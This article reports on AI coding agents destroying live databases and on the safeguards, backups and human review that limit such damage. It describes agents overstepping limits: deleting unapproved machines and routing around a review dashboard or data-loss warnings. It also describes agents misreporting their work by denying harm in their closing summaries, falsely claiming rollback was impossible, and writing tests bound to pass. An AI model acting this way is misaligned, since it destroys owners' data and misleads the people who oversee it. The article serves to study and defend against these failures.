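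In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' reports are wrong. They rebuilt reported accidents in isolated test environments and used ordinary code to check whether the agent had done harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). An owner who relies on the agent's closing summary could easily miss the damage.

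Wang and colleagues also had another model read 164 harmful sessions by two agents. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, such as a file showing that a test used the production database. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the danger in its text. If an agent later explained that it had weighed the risks and ignored the rules, it would be describing deliberation that does not appear in those transcripts.

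However, the transcript may not show everything that affects the model's choice. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos 5 and found signs that the model is aware of crossing a line when it takes a reckless or destructive action. This is better evidence than a confession because it comes from during the action. But none of the four cases involved Mythos 5, so the finding can't establish what happened in them.

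Some agents do report their mistakes promptly. In the Prisma case, the agent interrupted its work, told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. That report was useful because the developer could check it by opening the database.

### Damage that leaves the app running

All four owners learned of the deletion quickly because something stopped working or the agent told them. Other errors leave the app running with wrong data. Migrations are a common source of these errors, and Madden notes that they traditionally include no check that the result is what the author intended.

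Suppose the clinic's app stores patients like this:

| id | name | phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 555 0101 |
| 2 | Ben | 555 0102 |
| 3 | Carla | 555 0103 |

The manager asks the agent to rename "phone" to "mobile" and make it a required field. The agent writes this migration:

```sql
alter table patients drop column phone;
alter table patients add column mobile text
  not null default 'unknown';
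```

The first command deletes the old column with its contents, and the second creates a new one. A database won't add a required column to a table that already has rows unless it has something to put in them, so the agent supplies the word "unknown". The result is:

| id | name | mobile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | unknown |
| 2 | Ben | unknown |
| 3 | Carla | unknown |

The correct migration would have renamed the column and kept the numbers:

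```sql
alter table patients rename column phone to mobile;
alter table patients alter column mobile set not null;
```

Both versions give the form its new label and accept new patients. In a development copy, the faulty version destroys only made-up phone numbers, so the preview looks fine. The clinic may not notice the loss until its text reminders stop arriving. By then it has taken new bookings, and restoring the whole database from an old backup would erase them.

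An agent can also overwrite valid records. If Anna changes her number and the code leaves out the condition that selects her row, the database gives all three patients the same number:

```sql
update patients set mobile = '555 0199';
```

The table still has three rows, each with a number in the right format, so a check that counts rows or looks for empty fields will pass.

Agents can also damage a database by filling gaps with realistic but invented data, which is harder to spot than a placeholder such as "unknown". In Lemkin's case, an agent invented 4,000 people. If an agent adds invented people to a table of real customers, the owner has to work out which records are real and may delete some of those by mistake.

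### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

The best-known collection of such accidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published in May 2026 by Cyera, which sells data security products. The researchers gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident database entries, press reports and developer discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

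Deletion is the most common kind of damage, with 65 cases, most of which involved coding agents. Another 30 cases disrupted services or machines, and 19 caused financial losses. The remaining 23 are "silent integrity failures", such as made-up records or faked test results, which resemble the quiet damage in the clinic's table.

Halamish and Tokarev list 137 cases of damage, 59 of poor access control and 22 of exposed data, which add up to 218 instead of 188. They don't say whether any cases belong to more than one category, which could explain the difference. They also define the 188 in two ways, first as cases without an attacker and later as cases that involved companies' production systems.

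Some individual cases are doubtful too. The article says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had announced a full recovery weeks earlier. Its example of a silent integrity failure is a scenario with no named company, taken from a report on deceptive AI behaviour. The collection also includes stalled robotaxis and a trading program that lost money, so not all 188 cases are accidents with coding agents.

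Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of its product for controlling agents, so the company has a commercial reason to present the problem as large. The collection is a useful list of ways agents do harm, but its totals need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Why press reports give no failure rate

The failure rate is the share of sessions in which an agent destroyed live data, out of all those in which it could have. It can't be calculated because nobody has published the total number of such sessions. Cyera's 65 deletions would be a rate of 0.65% if they came from 10,000 sessions, or 0.0065% if they came from a million.

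The first number is also incomplete, because companies often keep accidents quiet and many near misses never count as incidents. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents could run commands without approval. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and recorded no security incident, but the same access could have destroyed customer data.

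*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took an action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The other records are mostly researchers' demonstrations and reports of weaknesses. The 24% therefore reflects what people chose to publish, and it rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the percentage as the risk of using an agent.

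The growth in reports is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents that involved no attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. By then more people were using agents and more reporters were looking for these incidents, so the risk per session could have fallen even as reports increased.

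The reports also contain many errors. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Two other records conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Owners can assess their own exposure even without a known failure rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the PocketOS account is self-reported, but that anyone can test whether a single credential gives access to systems that should fail independently.

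### Model, permissions or interface?

Grigorev blames himself for the accident because he let an agent run commands that he should have checked. He told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so expertise alone did not protect him. Crane, who had used one of the most capable models available and given it explicit safety rules, blames Cursor and Railway.

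Madden blames these accidents on the tools that agents use and argues that they "aren't really agent failures". In one case, an agent that only had to add a field to a database deleted 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to production, and the tool's warning about data loss included the option that turns the warning off. An agent trying to get past an error is likely to use that option. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database or reset command, which is a reason for caution, but much of the criticism is of Prisma's own earlier versions, which makes it more credible.

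The model can also be at fault when the permissions are reasonable. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from OpenAI's own safety report. A user approved removing three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted the work on them. Several developers reported unauthorised deletions by the same model in July 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

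Wang and colleagues tested the competing explanations by rebuilding each accident alongside a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In the Replit reconstruction, the agent had to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests recreated a table in the production database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions. In the control version, the tests used a temporary database, and the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

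Across 108 such reconstructions, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between the reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained 2%. This supports those who blame permissions and interfaces, because the same model could be safe in one setup and destructive in another.

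The choice of model can still matter despite the 2% figure, because the five models were all fairly recent. Differences between generations are larger. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that on Anthropic's test of destructive actions in production, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted the PocketOS database.

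The software around the model may also matter. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit reconstruction in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, both agents asked for permission and deleted nothing, though each was tested only three times. Their reconstruction of the Terraform accident caused no harm in either product. Reports of such accidents often leave out the conversation that led to the command, so a failed reconstruction doesn't show that the original account was wrong.

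The experiments also help explain why Lemkin's repeated orders did so little. Wang and colleagues used the reconstructions in which each model failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. When the user's message repeated the rule, the models still did harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. A note that named the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database, worked better. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only one of 40 sessions, though some other models still did so in up to 62%. But whoever writes such a note must already know about the danger, and Crane did not know what his token could do.

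## Which technical barriers protect live data and cloud services?

An instruction, such as "don't change the live database", is text that a coding agent reads and may fail to follow. A permission is a rule that the database or cloud service enforces. Suppose the clinic gives its agent a database login with only this permission:

```sql
grant select on patients to agent;
```

The agent can read the patients table, but if it tries to delete patient records, the database returns a "permission denied" error, regardless of the agent's reasoning about its task.

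Coding tools can enforce permissions too. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. But an agent may be able to reach the same data another way. A University of Vermont guide notes that Claude Code can open a file with its built-in tools or through another program it starts, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. By contrast, a permission in the database applies to every command that uses the login.

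According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a post about connectors for AI agents, the company added warnings to query results telling agents not to follow commands hidden in the data. The warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase advises never connecting an agent directly to production data.

Some models follow instructions much better than others. When OpenAI tested its models on difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a new model can be worse than the one before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. An owner who relies on the model to follow instructions has to reassess the risk with every new model, whereas a database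 permission works the same way with all of them.

### Separate databases and test copies

An agent's mistakes don't reach live data if it works on a separate database. Supabase observes that vibe coders tend to build directly on the production database instead of setting up a separate one. Replit now gives apps both a development and a production database. Its agent can change the development database but can read production data only through a continuously updated, read-only copy. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature that followed the deletion of Jason Lemkin's data in July 2025.

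Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the app. If the clinic's manager has renamed the "phone" column, Replit asks during publishing whether the change is a rename. Unless the manager confirms that it is, Replit deletes the old column and all its phone numbers. The restriction on the agent also applies only to the production database that Replit manages. If the project's secrets include the password to an outside database, the agent may be able to change live data there.

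Separation also fails if the "test" address leads to the live system. AI Incident Database's *Production database servers* describes a case from 13 July 2026 in which the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up by emptying the users table, which was the real one because the project's test address pointed to the production database. If the project had used a test login that the production database rejects, the agent would have received an error and the table would have been left intact.

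To see what a migration will do to real patient records, the owner needs a temporary copy of the production database, because the development database contains only invented patients. Replit offers such a copy before publishing, with the migration already applied, so the manager can open the patients table and check whether the phone numbers are still there. Supabase's *Database Backups* describes a similar option for paid plans, which restores a backup into a new project.

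Such a copy contains real patient records, so it needs the same protection as the original. Supabase warns that a restored copy also includes any extensions that run scheduled tasks or contact other services, and recommends turning them off. Otherwise the clinic's test copy might send every patient a second appointment reminder.

### Credentials that can do less

Owners can limit what a credential permits, which systems it reaches and how long it works. Supabase's connector for coding agents has a read-only mode, and users can restrict it to one project or to certain tools, but they have to set these options themselves. Read-only mode prevents deletion but not leaks, because an agent that can read patient records can still repeat them somewhere else. Read-only mode also blocks legitimate work, such as repairing the database's structure.

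Until August 2026, Supabase's personal access tokens allowed anything their owner's account could do, in every project. Supabase (2026) began rolling out narrower tokens on 10 August, 11 months after listing them among its planned improvements. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* explains that tokens created in the dashboard are now limited by default. But logging in to Supabase's command-line tool through the browser still creates a token with full access, including to projects the developer creates later. Coding agents often work on the command line, so they may well find a full-access token. Even a limited token's restrictions don't apply to commands that connect with the database password.

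An employee may need more access than an agent working on the employee's behalf. On 3 September, the data storage company Snowflake released a limit on agents' permissions, described in *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). An active agent gets only the permissions that both the employee's role and the limit allow. An administrator has to set the limit, so it suits companies that have an administrator.

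Expiring credentials protect against forgotten tokens, such as the one the PocketOS agent used. Railway's connector for agents now uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk, according to Abdelwahab. Supabase has previewed database access that expires after a few minutes to 90 days, but each project's owner has to turn it on. Expiry does not slow down an agent while its credential is valid.

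### Locks, delays and previews

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud service refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. After losing the DataTalks.Club platform, Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that a command can still remove these protections. They are therefore much stronger if the agent's login lacks permission to change them.

Delayed deletion makes a service wait before it erases data. When PocketOS lost its volume, Railway's 48-hour delay did not yet cover deletions made through its programming interface. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface 11 days earlier, on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the delay to cover the interface and the deletion of backups.

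Railway now also emails the owner a link to cancel the deletion, according to a support reply in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The customer, meirelon, saw the volume still listed, thought the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could misread the delay in the same way.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes the clinic's volume at 18:00 on Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before the staff return to work. The delay also protects only the volume as a whole, not the tables inside it, so a command that empties the patients table takes effect at once.

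Some tools try to recognise agents and block them. Railway's command for deleting files from a volume does not run for an AI agent. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked agents it detects from running its most destructive commands until a person consents. In July, Prisma (2026) extended this to another command that can discard data. An agent that holds the database password can avoid these checks by connecting directly, and Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from doing so.

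A preview lists changes before anyone applies them. Terraform can produce a plan of everything it will create, change or delete. In the DataTalks.Club accident, such a plan would have listed the live database among the resources to delete. Grigorev now has the agent prepare the plan, then reads it and runs the commands himself. Railway's dashboard also collects changes for review, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it by using the programming interface.

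Prisma 8, which Madden introduced in July 2026, labels each migration step that would destroy data. It also records the version of each database's structure and runs a migration only if that version is the expected one. This catches many cases where the migration has the wrong database address. But if the development and production databases have the same version, the check won't stop a migration meant for one from running on the other. Developers can also set Prisma 8 to reject updates that don't specify which rows to change, which would have stopped the clinic's app from giving all three patients the same phone number.

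### How much data a backup can save

Suppose an agent deletes the clinic's database at 17:00. The recovery point is the latest moment to which the owner can restore the data, and the recovery time is how long it takes until the app works again.

| Backup arrangement | Recovery point | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup at 02:00, stored elsewhere | 02:00 | 15 hours |
| Continuous logs, saved every two minutes | 16:58 or later | At most 2 minutes |
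| Daily backup on the deleted volume | None | Everything |

If patients made 60 bookings between 02:00 and 17:00, the daily backup contains none of them. The staff don't know who is coming and have to reconstruct the bookings from emails and phone records. With continuous logs, they would probably lose one booking at most.

The provider keeps a full copy of the database and a continuous log that records every later change in order. To restore the data, it starts from the copy and repeats the logged changes up to a moment just before the deletion. Vendors call this point-in-time recovery. Supabase saves the log at least every two minutes while the database is in use, which is why the table lists two minutes.

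Even a recent backup can take a long time to restore. Supabase makes a project inaccessible during a restore, and larger databases take longer. In Grigorev's case, the nightly backup ran at 02:00 and the deletion happened at about 23:00. If AWS recovered that day's backup, the platform lost up to 21 hours of data. The recovery took 24 hours.

Backups also have to go back far enough. Suppose the clinic discovers after ten days that a migration replaced every phone number with "unknown". A seven-day history no longer contains the numbers. A 28-day history does, but restoring the whole database would erase ten days of bookings. A developer can instead restore the old data as a separate database, copy its patients table into the live one as `old_patients`, and fill in only what is missing:

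```sql
update patients
set mobile = old.phone
from old_patients as old
where patients.id = old.id
  and patients.mobile = 'unknown';
```

The last condition keeps any numbers that patients have corrected in the meantime. Railway's point-in-time recovery suits this repair because it creates a new database beside the original. Replit lets owners look at old data before restoring it, but the restore replaces the live data, and owners can't move forward to a later point afterward.

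### Backups that survive the accident

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains that only exported copies survive the deletion of a volume or a project. Its example stores those exports in the same Railway project, though it also allows storage outside Railway. Outside storage is safer, because an agent with a token for the whole Railway account might be able to delete the exports as well. The backup account's credentials should be kept where the agent can't find them.

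A database backup may not include everything the app stores. Supabase's backups leave out uploaded files and keep only the database records about them. If the clinic's patients upload referral letters, the clinic has to back up those letters separately.

A test restore shows whether a backup works and how long recovery takes. Grigorev has automated this with a script that builds a new database from the 02:00 backup at about 03:00 each night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The script then counts the rows in one table and stops the new database to save money. If production fails, he can start this copy. The count shows that the database is readable, but it would miss a column full of wrong phone numbers. Railway suggests also checking some recent records in the most important tables.

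Rehearsing a restore would also have helped Lemkin, because he would have known that the agent was wrong when it said a rollback was impossible. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive said at the time that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, attributes the agent's false claim partly to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

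### What vendors changed, and for whom

The table shows the main changes at three vendors and the protections they offer now, according to their own documents.

| Vendor | Change | On by default | Optional | Paid plan or extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases, July 2025; daily backups, September 2026 | Separate databases; seven days of point-in-time recovery | Daily backups | Daily backups; 28 days of point-in-time recovery |
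| Railway | Delay for deletions through the programming interface, April 2026 | 48-hour delay | Scheduled backups; point-in-time recovery; narrower tokens | Storage for backups and logs |
| Supabase | Narrower tokens, from August 2026 | Limited tokens in the dashboard | Read-only connector; expiring database access | Point-in-time recovery; test branches |

Railway made its change in direct response to the PocketOS deletion. Some of the other changes are less closely linked to an accident. Replit (2026) announced daily backups on 4 September, more than a year after Lemkin's accident, and presented them as an ordinary new feature. Supabase had promised narrower tokens after researchers showed how hidden instructions could make an agent leak a database, but it said that no customer had reported such a leak.

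Netlify keeps scheduled database backups for three days on its free plan and 30 days on its Pro plan. One version of Supabase's backup guide lists automatic daily backups only for paid plans. Another version lists them for free projects too, but recommends that owners of free projects regularly export their data. Those owners should assume they need their own copy.

Some default protections are also easy to turn off. A Replit user can disable point-in-time recovery, perhaps to save on storage, and won't notice any difference until they need to restore lost data.

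### Matching the barriers to the accidents

| Accident | What would have prevented it | What would have shortened the recovery | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin on Replit, July 2025 | A production database that the agent could not change | A rehearsed restore | Another instruction to leave the data alone |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deletion protection; separate cloud accounts; a careful reading of the Terraform plan | A tested backup outside Terraform's control | A read-only database login, because the agent deleted the database through AWS |
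| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to staging, or one that had expired | The 48-hour delay; backups under a different account | A separate staging system, which the company already had |
| Lemos, July 2026 | A test login that production rejects | Continuous logs | Delayed deletion of volumes |
| Website using Prisma, July 2026 | A copy of the database for the agent to repair; Prisma 8 | Continuous logs | Delayed deletion of volumes |

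A credential that could not delete production data would have prevented all five accidents. But Grigorev and the owner of the Prisma website wanted their agents to work on live systems, so such a credential might also have blocked the work. In these cases the agent can prepare the change on a copy, and a person or a separate program with its own login can apply it.

Most entries in the table are based on taking a single case, removing one cause, and assuming that everything else would have happened as before. But an agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did. The best experimental evidence is for separate databases, which protected the live records when Wang and colleagues recreated the Replit accident.

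Weaker evidence supports restricting what an agent can reach on a developer's computer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that GPT-5.6's unexpected file deletions were most common when users had given it full access and turned off the sandbox, which confines an agent to part of the machine. That conclusion comes from a handful of reports and doesn't account for how many people used the model in that mode without losing anything.

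The case for delayed deletion, expiring credentials and rehearsed restores is based on how they work and on accidents like these. The vendors' announcements include no comparison of losses before and after the changes. A better test would be to run agents on the same tasks with and without each barrier, and measure both the damage and how much of the work they finished.

### What the barriers cost

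The barriers make work slower. Grigorev, for example, now has to do Terraform work that he used to leave to his agent. Publishing a database change on Replit can briefly take the app offline. A read-only agent can find the cause of a fault in production, but someone else has to fix it.

Some barriers also cost money. Supabase charges about $100 a month for seven days of point-in-time recovery, on top of a paid plan. Replit includes seven days on every plan, though the history counts towards the customer's storage. After his accident, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

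For a non-programmer, the harder problem is setting up the barriers. Choosing how long Replit keeps its daily backups takes a few clicks, but automating Railway's exports requires a script, a file that describes the server, six settings and a schedule. The clinic's manager could ask the agent to do this, but the agent would then handle the credentials for backups it isn't supposed to be able to reach. For users like the manager, the platform has to supply separate databases, limited credentials and protected backups from the start.

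## Can people still review what the platform produces?

Permissions, delays and backups limit the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to check whether the app works as its owner intended. "Human oversight" of an AI-built app can mean reading the code, approving the agent's actions one by one, or judging the finished app by using it. Each reveals different faults, as the clinic's booking app shows.

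| Fault | Reading the code | Approving actions | Using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form saves the wrong date | Possibly | No | Yes |
| A patient can cancel someone else's booking by altering a request | Yes, if the reader looks for the missing check | Unlikely, because the agent only asks to edit a file | No, because the app's own pages never send such a request |
| The agent is about to empty the live patients table | No, if the command isn't part of the app's code | Yes, if the approver knows which database it will reach | Only afterwards |
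| Anyone with the link can open the staff page | No, if a platform setting controls this | Only if the agent asks before publishing | Yes, if the tester opens the page without logging in |

Reading the code is the best way to find a missing safeguard, but only for people who understand code. Requiring approval before the agent acts can prevent damage as well as reveal it. Using the app takes no technical skill, and the clinic's manager is probably the best judge of whether the booking form suits the clinic. But using the app tests only the situations the manager thinks to try.

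### How long it takes to read an app

The median app in Deng and colleagues' collection has 8,254 lines of code. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 21 hours to read all of it (8,254 ÷ 400 = 20.6). That speed is an assumption. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would take about 41 hours, and at 800 it would take about ten.

Review is more manageable if the reviewer reads each change as it arrives instead of leaving all 21 hours of reading until launch. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the median AI-authored change had 66 lines, which would take about ten minutes to read at the assumed speed. But a project that grows by a thousand lines a day still needs two and a half hours of reading a day.

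Some owners give up on reviewing the code. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of vibe coding, quotes a coder who complained that a 400-line program had grown to 3,000 lines and that "neither of us can read it anymore", where "us" apparently includes the AI. The study also found that some vibe coders consider reading code so tedious that they recommend asking the AI to audit its own work.

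### What vibe coders check

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 YouTube videos of vibe coders, including seven coding sessions totalling about 16 hours. Five of the seven coders accepted every change the AI made, and three never read the code. One of these three, who was not a trained programmer, opened no files in nearly five hours. This coder once sent 31 messages in a row containing only error messages, and turned on a mode that let the agent run commands without asking for permission.

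Another coder who never read the code was a professional programmer, so people who can review code don't always do it. When the AI told a different professional that all the tests had passed, the programmer suspected that it had written tests that were bound to pass, inspected the program while it ran, and found a bug.

Seven sessions are too few to show how common each habit is, and the coders were performing for an audience. One coder told viewers that they would accept everything "without even reading" because they were "full out vibe coding".

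*From Prompting to Verification* has a larger sample, with 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. Some non-developers said they never checked it, but no novices or professionals did. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

The three groups had similar opinions of the code's weaknesses, but non-developers more often said they gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. Warning non-developers that AI-generated code can be faulty would therefore achieve little by itself, since they already know this and lack the skill to act on it.

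*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' own accounts, found that skipping checks was the most common approach to quality, appearing in 36% of published accounts, ahead of manual testing or editing at 29%. The share of all vibe coders who skip checks may differ.

Using the app can reveal that something is wrong without revealing why. In an experience report also titled *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building a code analysis tool that didn't display its results correctly. Each time they asked the AI to fix it, the AI rewrote parts of the program and added error handling and debugging panels. The code grew by hundreds of lines each time, but the fault remained. When the developers finally read the code, by then much longer, they found a simple mismatch between the browser and server parts.

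### Approval fatigue

A coding agent that asks for approval before every command may ask hundreds of times during a project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. During each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

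An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful with a real customer database. But this doesn't explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, since the stakes stayed the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers run its agents for longer without interruption. The comparison doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because users may turn off a check that keeps interrupting their work.

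Many users had already turned off the permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, so for these users an automated check adds review where there was none.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans. Some of them may just want a different design, but they have evidently looked at the plan. An app builder could therefore ask for approval less often and describe the consequences in plain words, for example "This will delete the phone numbers of all 2,400 patients."

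Even an attentive person can't make a good decision if a request for approval leaves out the essential fact, as happened when Grigorev let his agent run `terraform destroy`.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Do people understand code that an AI wrote for them?

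A developer who accepts code without understanding it may later need to understand it to repair or extend the app. Researchers call this cognitive debt, and a quarter of the sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* report it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game based on noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students who used the agent produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code.

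All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete games. They did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less, though low engagement may explain both.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference. Its 35 participants, including students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Each task involved a single function, so the experiment doesn't show how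 large the gap would be in an app with a hundred files.

Other experiments found no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference between working with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), GitHub Copilot helped programmers extend an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. One participant, whose code passed all 13 tests, scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Working code is therefore poor evidence that its author can explain or repair it.

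People can also use AI to help them read code, but the results are mixed. In the experiment reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an AI assistant did not improve participants' comprehension, and their slower reaction times suggested a higher mental workload. But *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used an ordinary AI chatbot. Both groups had AI help, so the result shows that the form of the explanation matters, but not that people understand generated code as well as their own.

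These experiments mostly studied people who can program. The clinic's manager has no understanding of code to lose, and might learn something from a plain-language explanation. But the manager can't check the explanation against the code, so a wrong explanation could create false confidence.

AI may also weaken people's sense that the code is theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of their submitted code as their own, compared with 80.8% among students who didn't. A weaker sense of ownership could make them less willing to check the code, though these figures don't establish that.

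### A company that doubled its output

The strongest evidence that people can produce much more code without an obvious fall in quality comes from a study by He and colleagues, which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main program.

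By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI and can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

Review changed greatly over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
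|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. But AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, the step that adds a change to the main program.

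A steady revert rate suggests that faults people notice quickly, such as a page that stops loading, aren't becoming more common. But it misses flaws that nobody has discovered. A flaw that lets one patient cancel another's booking may stay in the clinic's app for years. The rate also leaves out the many faults that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. And it counts every revert equally, whether the fault was a misplaced button or an exposed database.

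The number of faults can also grow while the rate holds steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with AI use, while pull requests rose 1.8 times, so reverts per pull request fell even though developers were undoing more changes. The researchers found no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-authored changes, but they acknowledge that their data misses undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain.

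The company also had protections that someone using an app builder alone lacks. Colleagues or AI reviewers examined most changes, other programs checked test coverage and compliance with company policies, and trained developers could recognise a fault and undo it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* similarly reports that experienced developers give their agents detailed context and test the results. The clinic's manager works alone, may have no tests, and may hear of a fault only when a patient complains. The company's results are therefore weak evidence about apps built by non-programmers.

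Professional reviewers are under strain elsewhere too. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, the most experienced contributors to open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less new code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers left fewer comments per line.

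### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A change can pass its tests and never be undone, but still be poor work. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, sets a higher standard by measuring whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge an AI's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an evaluation in which an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests check its solution, and a grader applies criteria written by maintainers, such as whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

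FrontierCode uses hard problems, so a model's score doesn't show how often maintainers would accept its routine changes. Evidence from everyday work is mixed. He et al. cite research in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

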